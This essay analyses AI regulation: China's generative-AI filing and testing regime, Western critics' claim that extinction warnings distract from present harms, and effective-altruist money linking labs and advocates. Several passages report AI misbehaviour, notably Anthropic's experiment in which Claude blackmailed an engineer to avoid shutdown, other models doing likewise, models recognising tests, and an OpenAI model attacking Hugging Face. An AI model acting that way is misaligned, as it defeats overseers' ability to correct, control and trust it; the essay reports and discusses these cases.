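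The text of the Chinese government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) added little to this. Article 17 tells providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. Practice was different, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. In the spring of 2024, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process, and they described two parallel systems. The old algorithm filing was largely a formality, but public-facing generative models also faced a second, much harder filing, in which officials tested the model before launch. Regulators did not use the lawyers' name for this second filing, and one lawyer explained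 that practice had started first and formal law might follow.

The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, describes the steps of this harder filing. The company gets a form from the provincial internet office, assesses its own model, and submits the assessment along with its data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions. It also provides test accounts with and without its content filters, so that officials can see what the model produces unfiltered. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company adjusts it and tries again. Once it passes, the province sends the application to the national office, which reviews the model again and issues a filing number. A company that fails at the national stage has to start over.

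The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, sets numerical thresholds for the tests. It lists 31 kinds of risk, including subversion of state power, discrimination, leaked trade secrets and unfair competition, and at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers must be free of all of them. The recommended method uses at least 10,000 blocked keywords, which the company updates weekly, and at least 2,000 test questions, which it updates monthly. To test refusals, it adds two sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The second set covers subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company can't pass simply by making its model avoid politics. Such standards are formally voluntary, but China Briefing's *China's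 Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* explains that regulators often measure compliance with binding laws against them.

Scholars disagree about whether this is licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many firms merely had to register their assessments with local offices, and Matt Sheehan, who wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Sheehan's description fits the Guangzhou guide better, since the company gets its number only after two rounds of review. Public access triggers the filing requirement, so even a weak chatbot has to file if the public can use it, while a very powerful model kept in the laboratory does not. This is very different from the trigger Altman proposed and closer to Ng's idea of regulating by application and reach, though without his leniency toward services with few users.

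Companies that build on another firm's filed model can use a lighter procedure called registration (登记), which the local internet office handles. Under the Guangzhou guide, applicants don't have to submit a security assessment report. According to Sabio (2026), in *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*, only applications that call the filed model unchanged qualify. A company that fine-tunes a model, or runs an open-weight model for the public on its own servers, will usually need the full filing. Sabio writes for AppInChina, which sells help with these procedures, so this advice may be overcautious.

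### Who has filed

By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the latest official notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier figures in the table come from Singer and Sheehan, from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

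| End of | Filed services, in total | Registered applications, in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | – |
| 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Between June and October 2026, companies completed 357 registrations and 257 filings, so most of the recent growth is in products that depend on someone else's model.

Filing is concentrated in a few places. Yicai's *北京：新增20款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) gives Beijing 279 filed services by August 19, 2026, about a quarter of the national total. In January, the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) put the city's share at 30 percent. TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026) doesn't make clear which of the two procedures its Shanghai total covers. Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen, had 47 registered applications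 in April 2026.

The official notices do not sort filers by size, the breakdown that would matter most for the capture argument. The 955 registrations did not all come from start-ups. Sabio's examples from May and June 2026 include Tencent Music, the appliance maker Gree, the state news agency Xinhua, the ride-hailing company Didi and two hospitals. The regulator publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot count the companies that gave up. Bit Wise cites a May 2024 estimate by the technology outlet 36Kr that about 45 percent of China's 305 large models had filed successfully, but academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to launch them.

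### What filing costs

The best evidence on prices comes from ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, published in March 2026. Its author posed as a student start-up that had fine-tuned a model from Alibaba and asked vendors on the shopping site Taobao to handle the filing. The vendors quoted ¥15,000 to ¥80,000 (roughly $2,000 to $11,000). Review typically took two to five months, and a company that had to start again might wait a year. One vendor warned that some industries needed more than 500 pages of documents. The vendors profit when the process looks difficult, but their quotes exclude the technical work, which the start-up has to do itself.

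GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing's internet office cut the average filing time from four months to two by giving companies one-on-one guidance. Companies also need to complete the older algorithm filing, which takes up to 40 working days according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?*.

For the invented start-up in the earlier audit-rule example, which has revenue of $20 million, even the highest quote is less than 0.1 percent of annual revenue. For a student team with no revenue, it is a lot of money, and the delay can cost more than the paperwork. Suppose a team of five spends ¥150,000 a month on wages and rent. A four-month review then costs them ¥600,000 before launch, more than seven times the highest quote. Alibaba may wait just as long, but it has other products to sell in the meantime. The small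 team could sell to businesses or launch abroad first, which Bit Wise thinks some companies may do.

ChinaTalk observes that the student start-up faces the same requirements as Alibaba. That is nearly true of the standard, although it lets the number of monitoring staff vary with the size of the service. China's regulators can make allowances for small firms. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, for example, describes simplified data-protection duties for companies that handle the personal information of fewer than 100,000 people. The filing rules for generative AI have no equivalent.

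Skipping the process is also risky. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of a national campaign against AI abuses dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products. Sabio says missing filings and registrations were among the campaign's targets, but the 14,000 also includes products with other violations.

### Dependence on larger firms

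The lighter route is open only to applications that leave a filed model unchanged, which gives start-ups a reason to rent a model instead of adapting one. The rent goes to the model's owner, who may also compete with the start-up. ChinaTalk is more optimistic, arguing that companies can save effort by building on open Chinese models whose weights have already passed review. But if Sabio is right, a start-up loses much of that saving once it fine-tunes the model or hosts it itself.

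Even a rich company may prefer to build on another firm's model. The Beijing government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) describes a Mercedes-Benz in-car assistant that uses a model from Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. Mercedes-Benz still had to go through national filing. The arrangement favours companies that own good filed models, which include DeepSeek and other young companies as well as large, established firms.

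Large firms also help to write the tests. The 2025 standard lists 41 drafting organisations, of which 23 are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and the payments company Ant. This is limited evidence of capture, because the list also includes the younger developers DeepSeek, MiniMax, 01.AI and ModelBest, and omits Tencent and Douyin's owner, ByteDance. The other 18 drafters are universities, research institutes and state bodies, including an institute of the Ministry of Public Security. State influence is stronger in the AI safety working group that the same standards committee set up in March 2026. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the head of the Shanghai AI Lab chairs the group and all four vice-chairs come from state institutions.

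Baidu, NetEase and the safety company RealAI all helped draft the standard, and ChinaTalk lists all three among the firms that sell services for testing and securing models. This is a more suspicious overlap, and it has little to do with company size. The three could profit from a demanding standard even if it did nothing to keep out their rivals. No available evidence shows that they pushed for harder tests, but anyone looking for capture in the filing system should probably start with them.

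### Newcomers under the same rules

MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports that 55,000 generative AI companies were founded in those six months. One would expect few new firms if filing were a serious barrier. Most of the 55,000 presumably don't run their own model, and the figure doesn't measure how many survive. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the rules have closed the market.

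This is partly because the Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The lawyers 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) pointed out in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development") that the April draft had lacked this clear exemption, and that adding it greatly reduced the burden while a model was still in development. A start-up can therefore train a model, show it to investors and use it internally before it spends anything on filing. Altman's proposal, by contrast, would have covered the development of models above his threshold as well as their release.

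In many places, ChinaTalk found, completing a filing also makes a company eligible for local government rewards, research refunds or cheap computing power, sometimes worth hundreds of thousands or even millions of yuan. That could make the ¥80,000 cost a good investment. But many schemes require a minimum model size or a locally incorporated company, and some award the money by competition. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), a call for subsidy applications, offers vouchers for computing power, training data and the use of other companies' models, with one-person companies among its priorities. The model vouchers lower costs for small developers, but the money goes to the firms that supply the models.

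DeepSeek is the most famous counterexample to the claim that filing protects incumbents. In 2024 it was a little-known start-up connected to the hedge fund High-Flyer, and early in 2025 its R1 model matched the best American models. Moonshot, another young company, was well known enough by February 2025 that People's Daily (2025) quoted a law student who used its Kimi model to look up new legislation. Both companies rose under the same rules as Baidu and Alibaba. Their success shows that filing does not stop a well-funded newcomer, but it does not show how filing would affect the student team, which might not survive a few months' delay.

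The filing system probably gives large firms a modest advantage over very small ones, mostly because large firms can more easily withstand the wait. It does not seem to have protected them from serious competitors.

### Who wanted the rules

Carpenter and Moss's test also requires intent, and the known lobbying is evidence against it. Baidu and other large companies wanted softer rules in 2023, which helped their small rivals too. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* gives another example of large firms resisting the state: Alibaba and Tencent refused to hand over data on their customers' loans. Chinese companies lobby quietly, so the public record is surely incomplete, but the purpose of the regime is easy to explain without their influence. Zou and Zhang, in a scholarly article on the Interim Measures, describe the Measures' main concern as the safety and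 security of information content. The party wanted control over what chatbots tell the public, and it would have wanted that whichever firms led the market. The case for capture therefore fails, at least on present evidence.

The rules discriminate much more clearly between Chinese and foreign services than between large and small firms. Article 20 lets the regulator have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules, and an application built on an unfiled foreign model can't use the lighter registration. The effect was visible even before the Interim Measures came into force. 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, report that on July 31, 2023, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services and told developers that their apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China. Foreign firms can enter the market if they comply, as Mercedes-Benz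 did. Apple has also filed its AI service, and Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to news that the filing now covers iPads and laptops. But Chinese developers of every size benefit from a home market where ChatGPT is largely absent, though the rules aren't the only reason for that, since OpenAI doesn't offer it there.

### Lawyers, scholars and a general AI law

Chinese lawyers mostly treat filing as a practical problem. Those interviewed by Bit Wise complained that procedures were confusing and kept changing, and one said that the regulator was struggling with the number of applications and was considering full review only for high-risk models. In August 2024 the regulator's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the process and reduce companies' compliance costs. He thereby acknowledged that the costs matter, but not that they favour some firms over others.

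A general AI law could change the balance between large and small firms. China put off plans for one while it was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, but Merits & Tree reports that in July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planner, called for faster progress. Two groups of legal scholars have been working on proposals, one at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the other around the China University of Political Science and Law. AI Safety in China reports that both gave new prominence to extreme risks in the spring of 2026. The academy's group wants developers of foundation models to monitor their systems throughout their lifetime and to prevent catastrophes caused by a loss of control. In the American debate, critics attack duties like these as a moat that protects large firms. The academy's group has so far published only an outline of its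 latest draft, so it is not yet clear whether small developers would be exempt. Two scholars at Tongji University go further, proposing a permanent centre to assess open models, with possible limits on the spread of the most capable ones.

Chinese commentators who call American licensing a moat rarely seem to ask whether China's filing rules also favour large firms. Caution may partly explain this, since the regulator that runs the filing system also supervises the websites where they publish. They could fairly point out that Altman asked for licensing while Baidu lobbied for lighter rules, but that is a difference in motive. Anyone who infers capture merely because large firms can comply with a rule more easily would have to infer it in China too.

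## From 2023: The argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms

Ng and LeCun feared that talk of extinction would lead to too much regulation of AI, while other Western critics, many of them researchers who study how AI affects society, feared it would lead to too little. These critics argue that warnings about a future superintelligence distract from the harm AI companies already do. Chinese journalists have reported this argument and made similar ones, though usually without the critics' objections to police surveillance.

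### What the ethics critics wanted

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories by March 29, including Elon Musk. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the biases and environmental impact of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written the paper, objected to the letter on March 31 through DAIR, a research institute Gebru had founded.

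DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributed the harms of AI to the people and companies that deploy it. Its examples were exploited workers and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes these at length. The statement agreed with some of the open letter's proposals but said that hype about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed them. As TechCrunch reported in *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*, it called for regulation that enforces transparency and makes companies accountable for what they build.

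Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". She worked for Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and could lose business if governments restricted them, so her view of the letter calls for some caution. But DAIR's statement didn't ask for lighter rules.

The AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, made a similar argument. Its managing director, Sarah Myers West, said in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that the focus on hypothetical risks distracted from regulation and enforcement that people needed immediately. When Altman proposed licensing in May, she thought he had not gone far enough and, according to the institute, wanted limits on police use of AI and on the use of biometric data, such as face scans. Later that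 month, the heads of several labs joined scientists in signing a short statement about the risk of extinction from AI. In a reply quoted by Goudarzi (2023), Bender compared the signatories to people who scream about a monster so that nobody notices their data theft and energy use.

These critics distrusted the labs as much as Ng did, but they would have written a very different law. Unlike Ng's rules for applications, the kind of transparency rule DAIR wanted would also cover the underlying models, whether open-weight like Meta's or closed like OpenAI's. Limits on policing would also restrict the state, an idea that hardly comes up in the open-source critique.

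Their version of the capture argument is also the opposite of Ng's. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026), Gebru described the companies' warnings as "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning that they hoped to avoid liability under existing law. She spoke two days after several of the companies had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. In Ng's version, a captured regulator issues licences that only large firms can get, whereas in Gebru's it leaves those firms to regulate themselves. Both outcomes would suit OpenAI, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. Gebru's version fits the events of autumn 2026 better, though an administration that disliked regulation might have settled for voluntary standards whatever the companies said about extinction.

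A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, excerpted in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes governments compete to control AI, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. This criticism applies to any government that joins the competition, including Beijing, though a Chinese commentator could easily use it against Washington.

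### LeiTech on safety reports as marketing

In July 2026 LeiTech (雷科技), a Chinese consumer-technology outlet, asked in an article whether AI safety reports had become a marketing tactic. It pointed out that labs tend to publish these reports when they launch a model, and that a story about an AI committing blackmail gets far more coverage than a ten-point gain on a benchmark. Readers then take the danger as proof that the model is capable. That October, Michael Serazio made much the same point about extinction warnings in his Fortune article *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*.

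LeiTech's main example is an Anthropic experiment in which the model Claude handled a fictional company's email. When Claude learned that an engineer named Kyle planned to shut it down and was having an affair, it threatened to expose him. The article misstates several facts about this and other cases.

| LeiTech's claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude chose blackmail in 84% of runs, and in 96% when told that its replacement was better | The figures come from two different experiments, which Anthropic published in May and June 2025 |
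| Google answered the blackmail report with its own report on state-backed hackers | Google's report came out in January 2025, about four months earlier |
| Every OpenAI upgrade brings a higher risk rating | OpenAI rated o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 all as medium risk |
| Meta released Llama 4 in June 2025 | Meta released it in April |
| Google DeepMind trained its Firefly model on rivals' images | Firefly belongs to Adobe, as LeiTech's next sentence implies |

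The mistakes about dates and ratings matter most, because LeiTech uses them to portray companies as competing to make each model sound more dangerous than the last. The story of Kyle also comes from the June study, which Anthropic published about a month after it launched Claude Opus 4. That study tested 16 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and many of them also resorted to blackmail, so it would have been a poor way to advertise Claude as uniquely powerful.

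虎嗅网's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026) ("Who is making us anxious about AI?"), republished from a WeChat account in September, describes the experiment more carefully. It explains that the researchers had closed off every legitimate way for the model to protect itself, and that headlines and short videos dropped this condition but kept the 96 percent figure. The article also accuses Anthropic of defining a danger and then charging for access to it. But if journalists removed the qualifications, Anthropic is not solely to blame for the exaggeration.

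The timing of the reports is weak evidence of marketing because an honest company would also publish at launch, when people start using the model and a report is most useful. LeiTech also says that commentators suspected Meta of hiding something when it released Llama 4 without a report. If publishing a report counts as advertising and withholding one counts as suspicious, nothing a company does could be evidence against the marketing theory.

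LeiTech's argument is stronger when it compares safety reports with scores on AnTuTu, an app that measures phone speed. Some manufacturers made phones that detected the app and ran at full speed only while it was open. The closest equivalent in AI is a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. LeiTech mentions that GPT-5 could recognise tests, which is a reason to doubt reassuring results, but treats it as another frightening story that helps sales.

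Outsiders can at least repeat an AnTuTu measurement. In the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, complains that Anthropic announced impressive security findings without a false-positive rate or a comparison with existing tools. Anthropic also withheld the model, so independent experts couldn't check the findings. This is a better objection than LeiTech's because Anthropic could answer it by publishing the missing figures or giving outside experts access.

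### Everyday harms

LeiTech accuses the labs of dwelling on extreme scenarios while scammers clone the voices of people's relatives and companies plant false information for chatbots to repeat. The second practice is called generative engine optimisation. China's state broadcaster exposed the business behind it in its annual consumer-rights programme in March 2026, and LeiTech's editors had encountered it when a brand's invented statistics appeared in their AI search results. LeiTech also mentions discriminatory recruitment software.

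LeiTech ends the article by asking whether the labs' safety reports contain even one page about a pensioner who loses her savings to a cloned voice. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) published a report on misuse of Claude. Its chapter on fraud includes a bot for romance scams and a service that created false identities. The chapter doesn't cover cloned voices, which scammers generally make with specialised audio software, but it shows that at least one lab reports on ordinary crime. LeiTech may still be right that such harms get too little space in the long reports that accompany new models.

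LeiTech wants leading AI companies to do more substantive safety work but, unlike DAIR and AI Now, doesn't call for a law requiring it. A Huxiu essay on Anthropic's draft bill came closer to the Western critics when it said the bill left out jobs, deepfakes and discrimination.

### The critics in Chinese

LeiTech cites none of the Western ethics critics, so it may well have reached its argument independently. Academic or official Chinese texts that cite Gebru, Bender or AI Now for the distraction argument are hard to find, but journalists have given Chinese readers fuller versions of it.

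In July 2026 Huxiu republished a translation of Robert Baird's profile of Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind. The profile describes one camp that fears losing control of AI and another that thinks this fear diverts attention from problems such as biased algorithms, and attributes part of their quarrel to mutual contempt. Gabriel tries to connect the two. He argues that even if engineers could give an AI any values they liked, a society whose members disagree would still have to decide whose values to use and who gets to choose.

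In *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) ("AI companies keep warning of doomsday: real worry or another way of showing off?"), the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网科技) relayed a discussion among TechCrunch's editors. One editor, Anthony Ha, warned that talk of extinction could draw attention away from job losses and the energy use of data centres. He also thought the labs' growing doubts about whether they could control their models were themselves a serious risk. The article included both remarks and said many researchers were probably sincere.

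The fullest Chinese account is an interview with Gebru by The Paper, which the financial site East Money (东方财富网) reposted as *"随机鹦鹉"论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026). The interviewer, Liu Dong (刘栋), asked about an OpenAI model that had attacked Hugging Face during testing. Gebru replied that the researchers had trained the model to exploit weaknesses and then failed to isolate it. So talk of an escaped superintelligence, she argued, was a way to avoid admitting incompetence. She defined the problem as a lack of real regulation, and The Paper explained the term regulatory capture (监管俘获) to its readers.

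Gebru's explanation of the incident is plausible, but it doesn't remove the worry about control. A model's attack on another company is evidence about the model as well as about the human lapse that allowed it. She also takes false claims by chatbots as evidence against existential risk, although a system can be both unreliable and dangerous. Liu had asked her about a case that fits both descriptions, in which a US military system reportedly mistook a merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material and nearly led officers to board it.

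Gebru criticised Chinese companies too. She credited DeepSeek with showing what developers could do with older chips, but objected that it was still training a giant model on huge amounts of data, like its American rivals. She would prefer small organisations around the world to build small models for particular tasks. A state-owned outlet therefore published an argument against the approach of China's leading AI companies.

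In the parts of the interview about AI risk and large models, the only government use of AI mentioned is by the American military. *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a Scientific American essay by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, opens with wrongful arrests and "an expanding surveillance dragnet". LeiTech's list of everyday harms includes neither. A consumer-technology writer may have been thinking only about consumers, and a Chinese editor would have obvious reasons to avoid police surveillance. Whatever the reason, a criticism of companies and governments becomes mainly a criticism of American companies. The original criticism would also apply in China, where the filing rules cover services offered to the public but not what the police use internally.

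### Whether one worry crowds out the other

Experimental evidence counts against the claim that extinction warnings make people worry less about present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits, and then rated their concerns. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Throughout, participants worried more about these immediate harms than about catastrophe. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi concluded that the public debate need not be a choice between immediate and catastrophic risks.

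The experiments measured what people felt after reading a few headlines. They can't show how a year of such headlines would affect people, or what a legislature drops from its agenda when ministers are preoccupied with superintelligence. They also included no one in China. DAIR and AI Now were at least as concerned with the priorities of regulators, who have limited time and may have to drop one issue to take up another, even if the public can worry about both. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues on similar grounds that researchers with scarce resources should deal with urgent harms first. That is reasonable, but it assumes that money and people not devoted to existential risk would go to those harms.

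The legislative record only partly supports the critics. The White House's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and also told agencies to address AI discrimination in housing and criminal justice. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts that people sometimes use one concern to dismiss another, but argues that this is the exception. The pause letter's organisers also claimed to serve both causes. Future of Life Institute (2023) said the six-month pause would give people time to develop audits and safety standards and to reduce harm to democracy and the economy. Zeng Yi, a Chinese scientist who signed the letter, told 沈 (2023) that irresponsible development could cause serious and urgent harm in the short term.

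A single rule can sometimes address both present harms and extinction risks. A law requiring labs to isolate dangerous tests and report any failure would address the negligence Gebru saw in the Hugging Face incident and the loss of control that others feared. Independent audits could check a model for bias and for help with biological weapons, although the auditors would need different skills. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* already grades seven companies on both immediate harms and catastrophic risks, and Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+.

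Other rules address only present harms or only extinction risks. A licensing rule based on computing power would not cover a small recruitment program that discriminates against women, and a ban on police use of face recognition would not stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen. Legislators who want to prevent both need separate provisions, and may have to drop one to get a bill passed. Chinese legislators could face the same choice if a general AI law adds duties on loss of control to the filing system's existing tests for discrimination.

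## From late 2023: Effective-altruist money, and whether labs and advocates are one lobby

Much of the Western work on catastrophic AI risk depends on money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. Its early donors paid for mosquito nets to prevent malaria, and from about 2015 some of the largest also paid for research on dangers that might kill everyone. In October 2023 American journalists traced this money to Washington, and their reports raised the suspicion that the AI labs and the campaigners who warn about them are one lobby.

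### Fellows and grants in Washington

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), a Politico article, described the grants made by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 the foundation set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that helps people with technical knowledge find temporary posts in government or think tanks and pays their salaries.

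By autumn 2023, Horizon fellows worked in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators working most closely with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired Altman's hearing and now had his own licensing plan.

The think tanks received far more. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. The RAND Corporation received $15.5 million over two months in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, had received $5.2 million.

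The ties to Anthropic were personal as well as financial. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was a trustee of the body meant to keep the company to its mission. Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with her brother Dario, the chief executive. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017.

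Tim Stretton, who monitors Congress for the Project On Government Oversight, said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". That goes further than the evidence, since a foundation paid the fellows and Bordelon identified only one who had come from a lab. Lazzaro's summary for Fortune also goes further than the evidence in describing Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence", since Horizon listed its fellows' posts on its own website, where Bordelon found many of them.

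An email from Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher and effective altruist, is better evidence of secrecy. On April 19, 2023, Alstott sent several people a detailed proposal for licensing AI, said about 40 congressional staffers had already seen it, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the document wasn't final. Open Philanthropy's account of the fellowship was also incomplete. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk, yet a 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the programme would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophes, though it added that applicants need not hold any particular worldview.

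Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesman, answered the capture argument by saying that rules for the most powerful models impose costs on OpenAI and Anthropic but not on start-ups and independent researchers, whose systems are less dangerous. Start-ups avoid those costs only if they stay below the threshold. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that only a few companies could cope with licensing.

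Later reports widened the charge. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* cites more than half a dozen sceptical researchers who thought effective-altruist money was distorting how policymakers discussed AI safety. The left-wing Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accuses think tanks funded by the movement of promoting a hawkish policy on China, and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* notes that effective altruists tend to favour export controls. These two articles would be more useful to a Chinese writer criticising American hegemony than to one alleging regulatory capture, because they are about American power and contain little about protecting companies from competitors.

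### The OpenAI board crisis in Chinese

Chinese business readers encountered effective altruism a month after Bordelon's report, through news of Altman's dismissal from OpenAI. The board dismissed him on November 17, 2023, and he was back within five days. Two of the directors who voted to remove him had connections to the movement. Tasha McCauley was on the board of one of its charities, and Helen Toner worked at CSET.

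Cailian Press (财联社), a financial news service, presented effective altruism as the "invisible hand" behind the crisis at OpenAI. Its article closely resembles a Wall Street Journal report, *How Effective Altruism Split Silicon Valley—and Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI* (McMillan and Seetharaman, 2023). The Cailian article is mostly neutral. It explains why effective altruists fear advanced AI, then quotes people who dislike them, including the investors Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen. Altman himself had called the movement flawed.

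The article lists open source and decentralisation among the things effective altruists consider good for the world, and describes profit-seeking companies as contrary to their ideas. This passage looks odd today because effective altruists who work on AI have mostly been wary of releasing the weights of powerful models, and later Chinese critics accused the movement of that wariness. The article also suggests that three of the four directors who removed Altman were effective altruists, but it counts the scientist Ilya Sutskever among them only because he shared some of the movement's worries about safety.

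The crisis counts against the idea of a single lobby, since directors linked to the movement had tried to remove the head of the leading lab. But the dispute was not simply between safety and profit. The board said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, and did not mention a disagreement about safety. Finance Association also reported that the directors had wanted to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, so they weren't hostile to every lab.

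Chinese writing about effective-altruist money from the next two years is hard to find. It reappeared in the second half of 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public.

### The case for one lobby

By then the connections had grown closer. Karnofsky had moved to Anthropic, and Wiblin then interviewed him about the many kinds of practical AI safety work now available. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving the foundation after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. Both men had advised the movement's largest donor on how dangerous AI might be and now worked for a company that builds it.

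Their donors also overlap. Besides Moskovitz, they share Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who led the 2021 investment in Anthropic. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, and was for years a major backer of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that superhuman AI will probably kill everyone. According to Pirate Wires (2026), well over $100 billion could become available for giving when the labs' employees sell the shares they have pledged to charity. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objected to the fortunes that Anthropic's stock-market listing had just given effective altruists on its staff.

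Moskovitz promised in 2023 to put any profit from his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. That addresses the accusation of personal greed, but a foundation that will receive the proceeds of Anthropic shares still has an interest in the company's success, because it can give away more if Anthropic does well.

Anthropic now pays for advocacy directly too. The state broadcaster's account Yuyuan Tantian reports in 凤凰网's *Anthropic得了美国病* ("Anthropic has caught the American disease", 2026) that the company spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and gave $40 million to an organisation concerned with regulating AI risks. Yuyuan Tantian is hostile to Anthropic and does not name the organisation, so the $40 million figure needs some caution.

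Labs and advocates also use the same policy terms, such as frontier models, computing thresholds and tests for dangerous capabilities. Alstott's licensing proposal was circulating in Congress four weeks before Altman proposed licensing to the Senate. This needn't mean either side copied the other, because people worried about the same models tend to think of similar rules.

The argument that labs and advocates are one lobby doesn't require a plot, because a donor who values good relations with the labs may prefer groups that don't upset them. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has complained that effective-altruist institutions avoid funding campaigns like hers for this reason. If she is right, the advocates who would fight the labs hardest stay short of money, and the ones senators meet are more accommodating. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry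 to Stop It*, Williams (2026) also thinks the movement has grown too close to the companies, but writes as someone who wants them stopped.

### Where their positions split

Labs and advocates can be one lobby only if they want roughly the same laws, and Bordelon's report already showed disagreement over licensing. Matheny recommended it to Congress while he was a trustee of Anthropic, but Jack Clark, one of the company's co-founders, had opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

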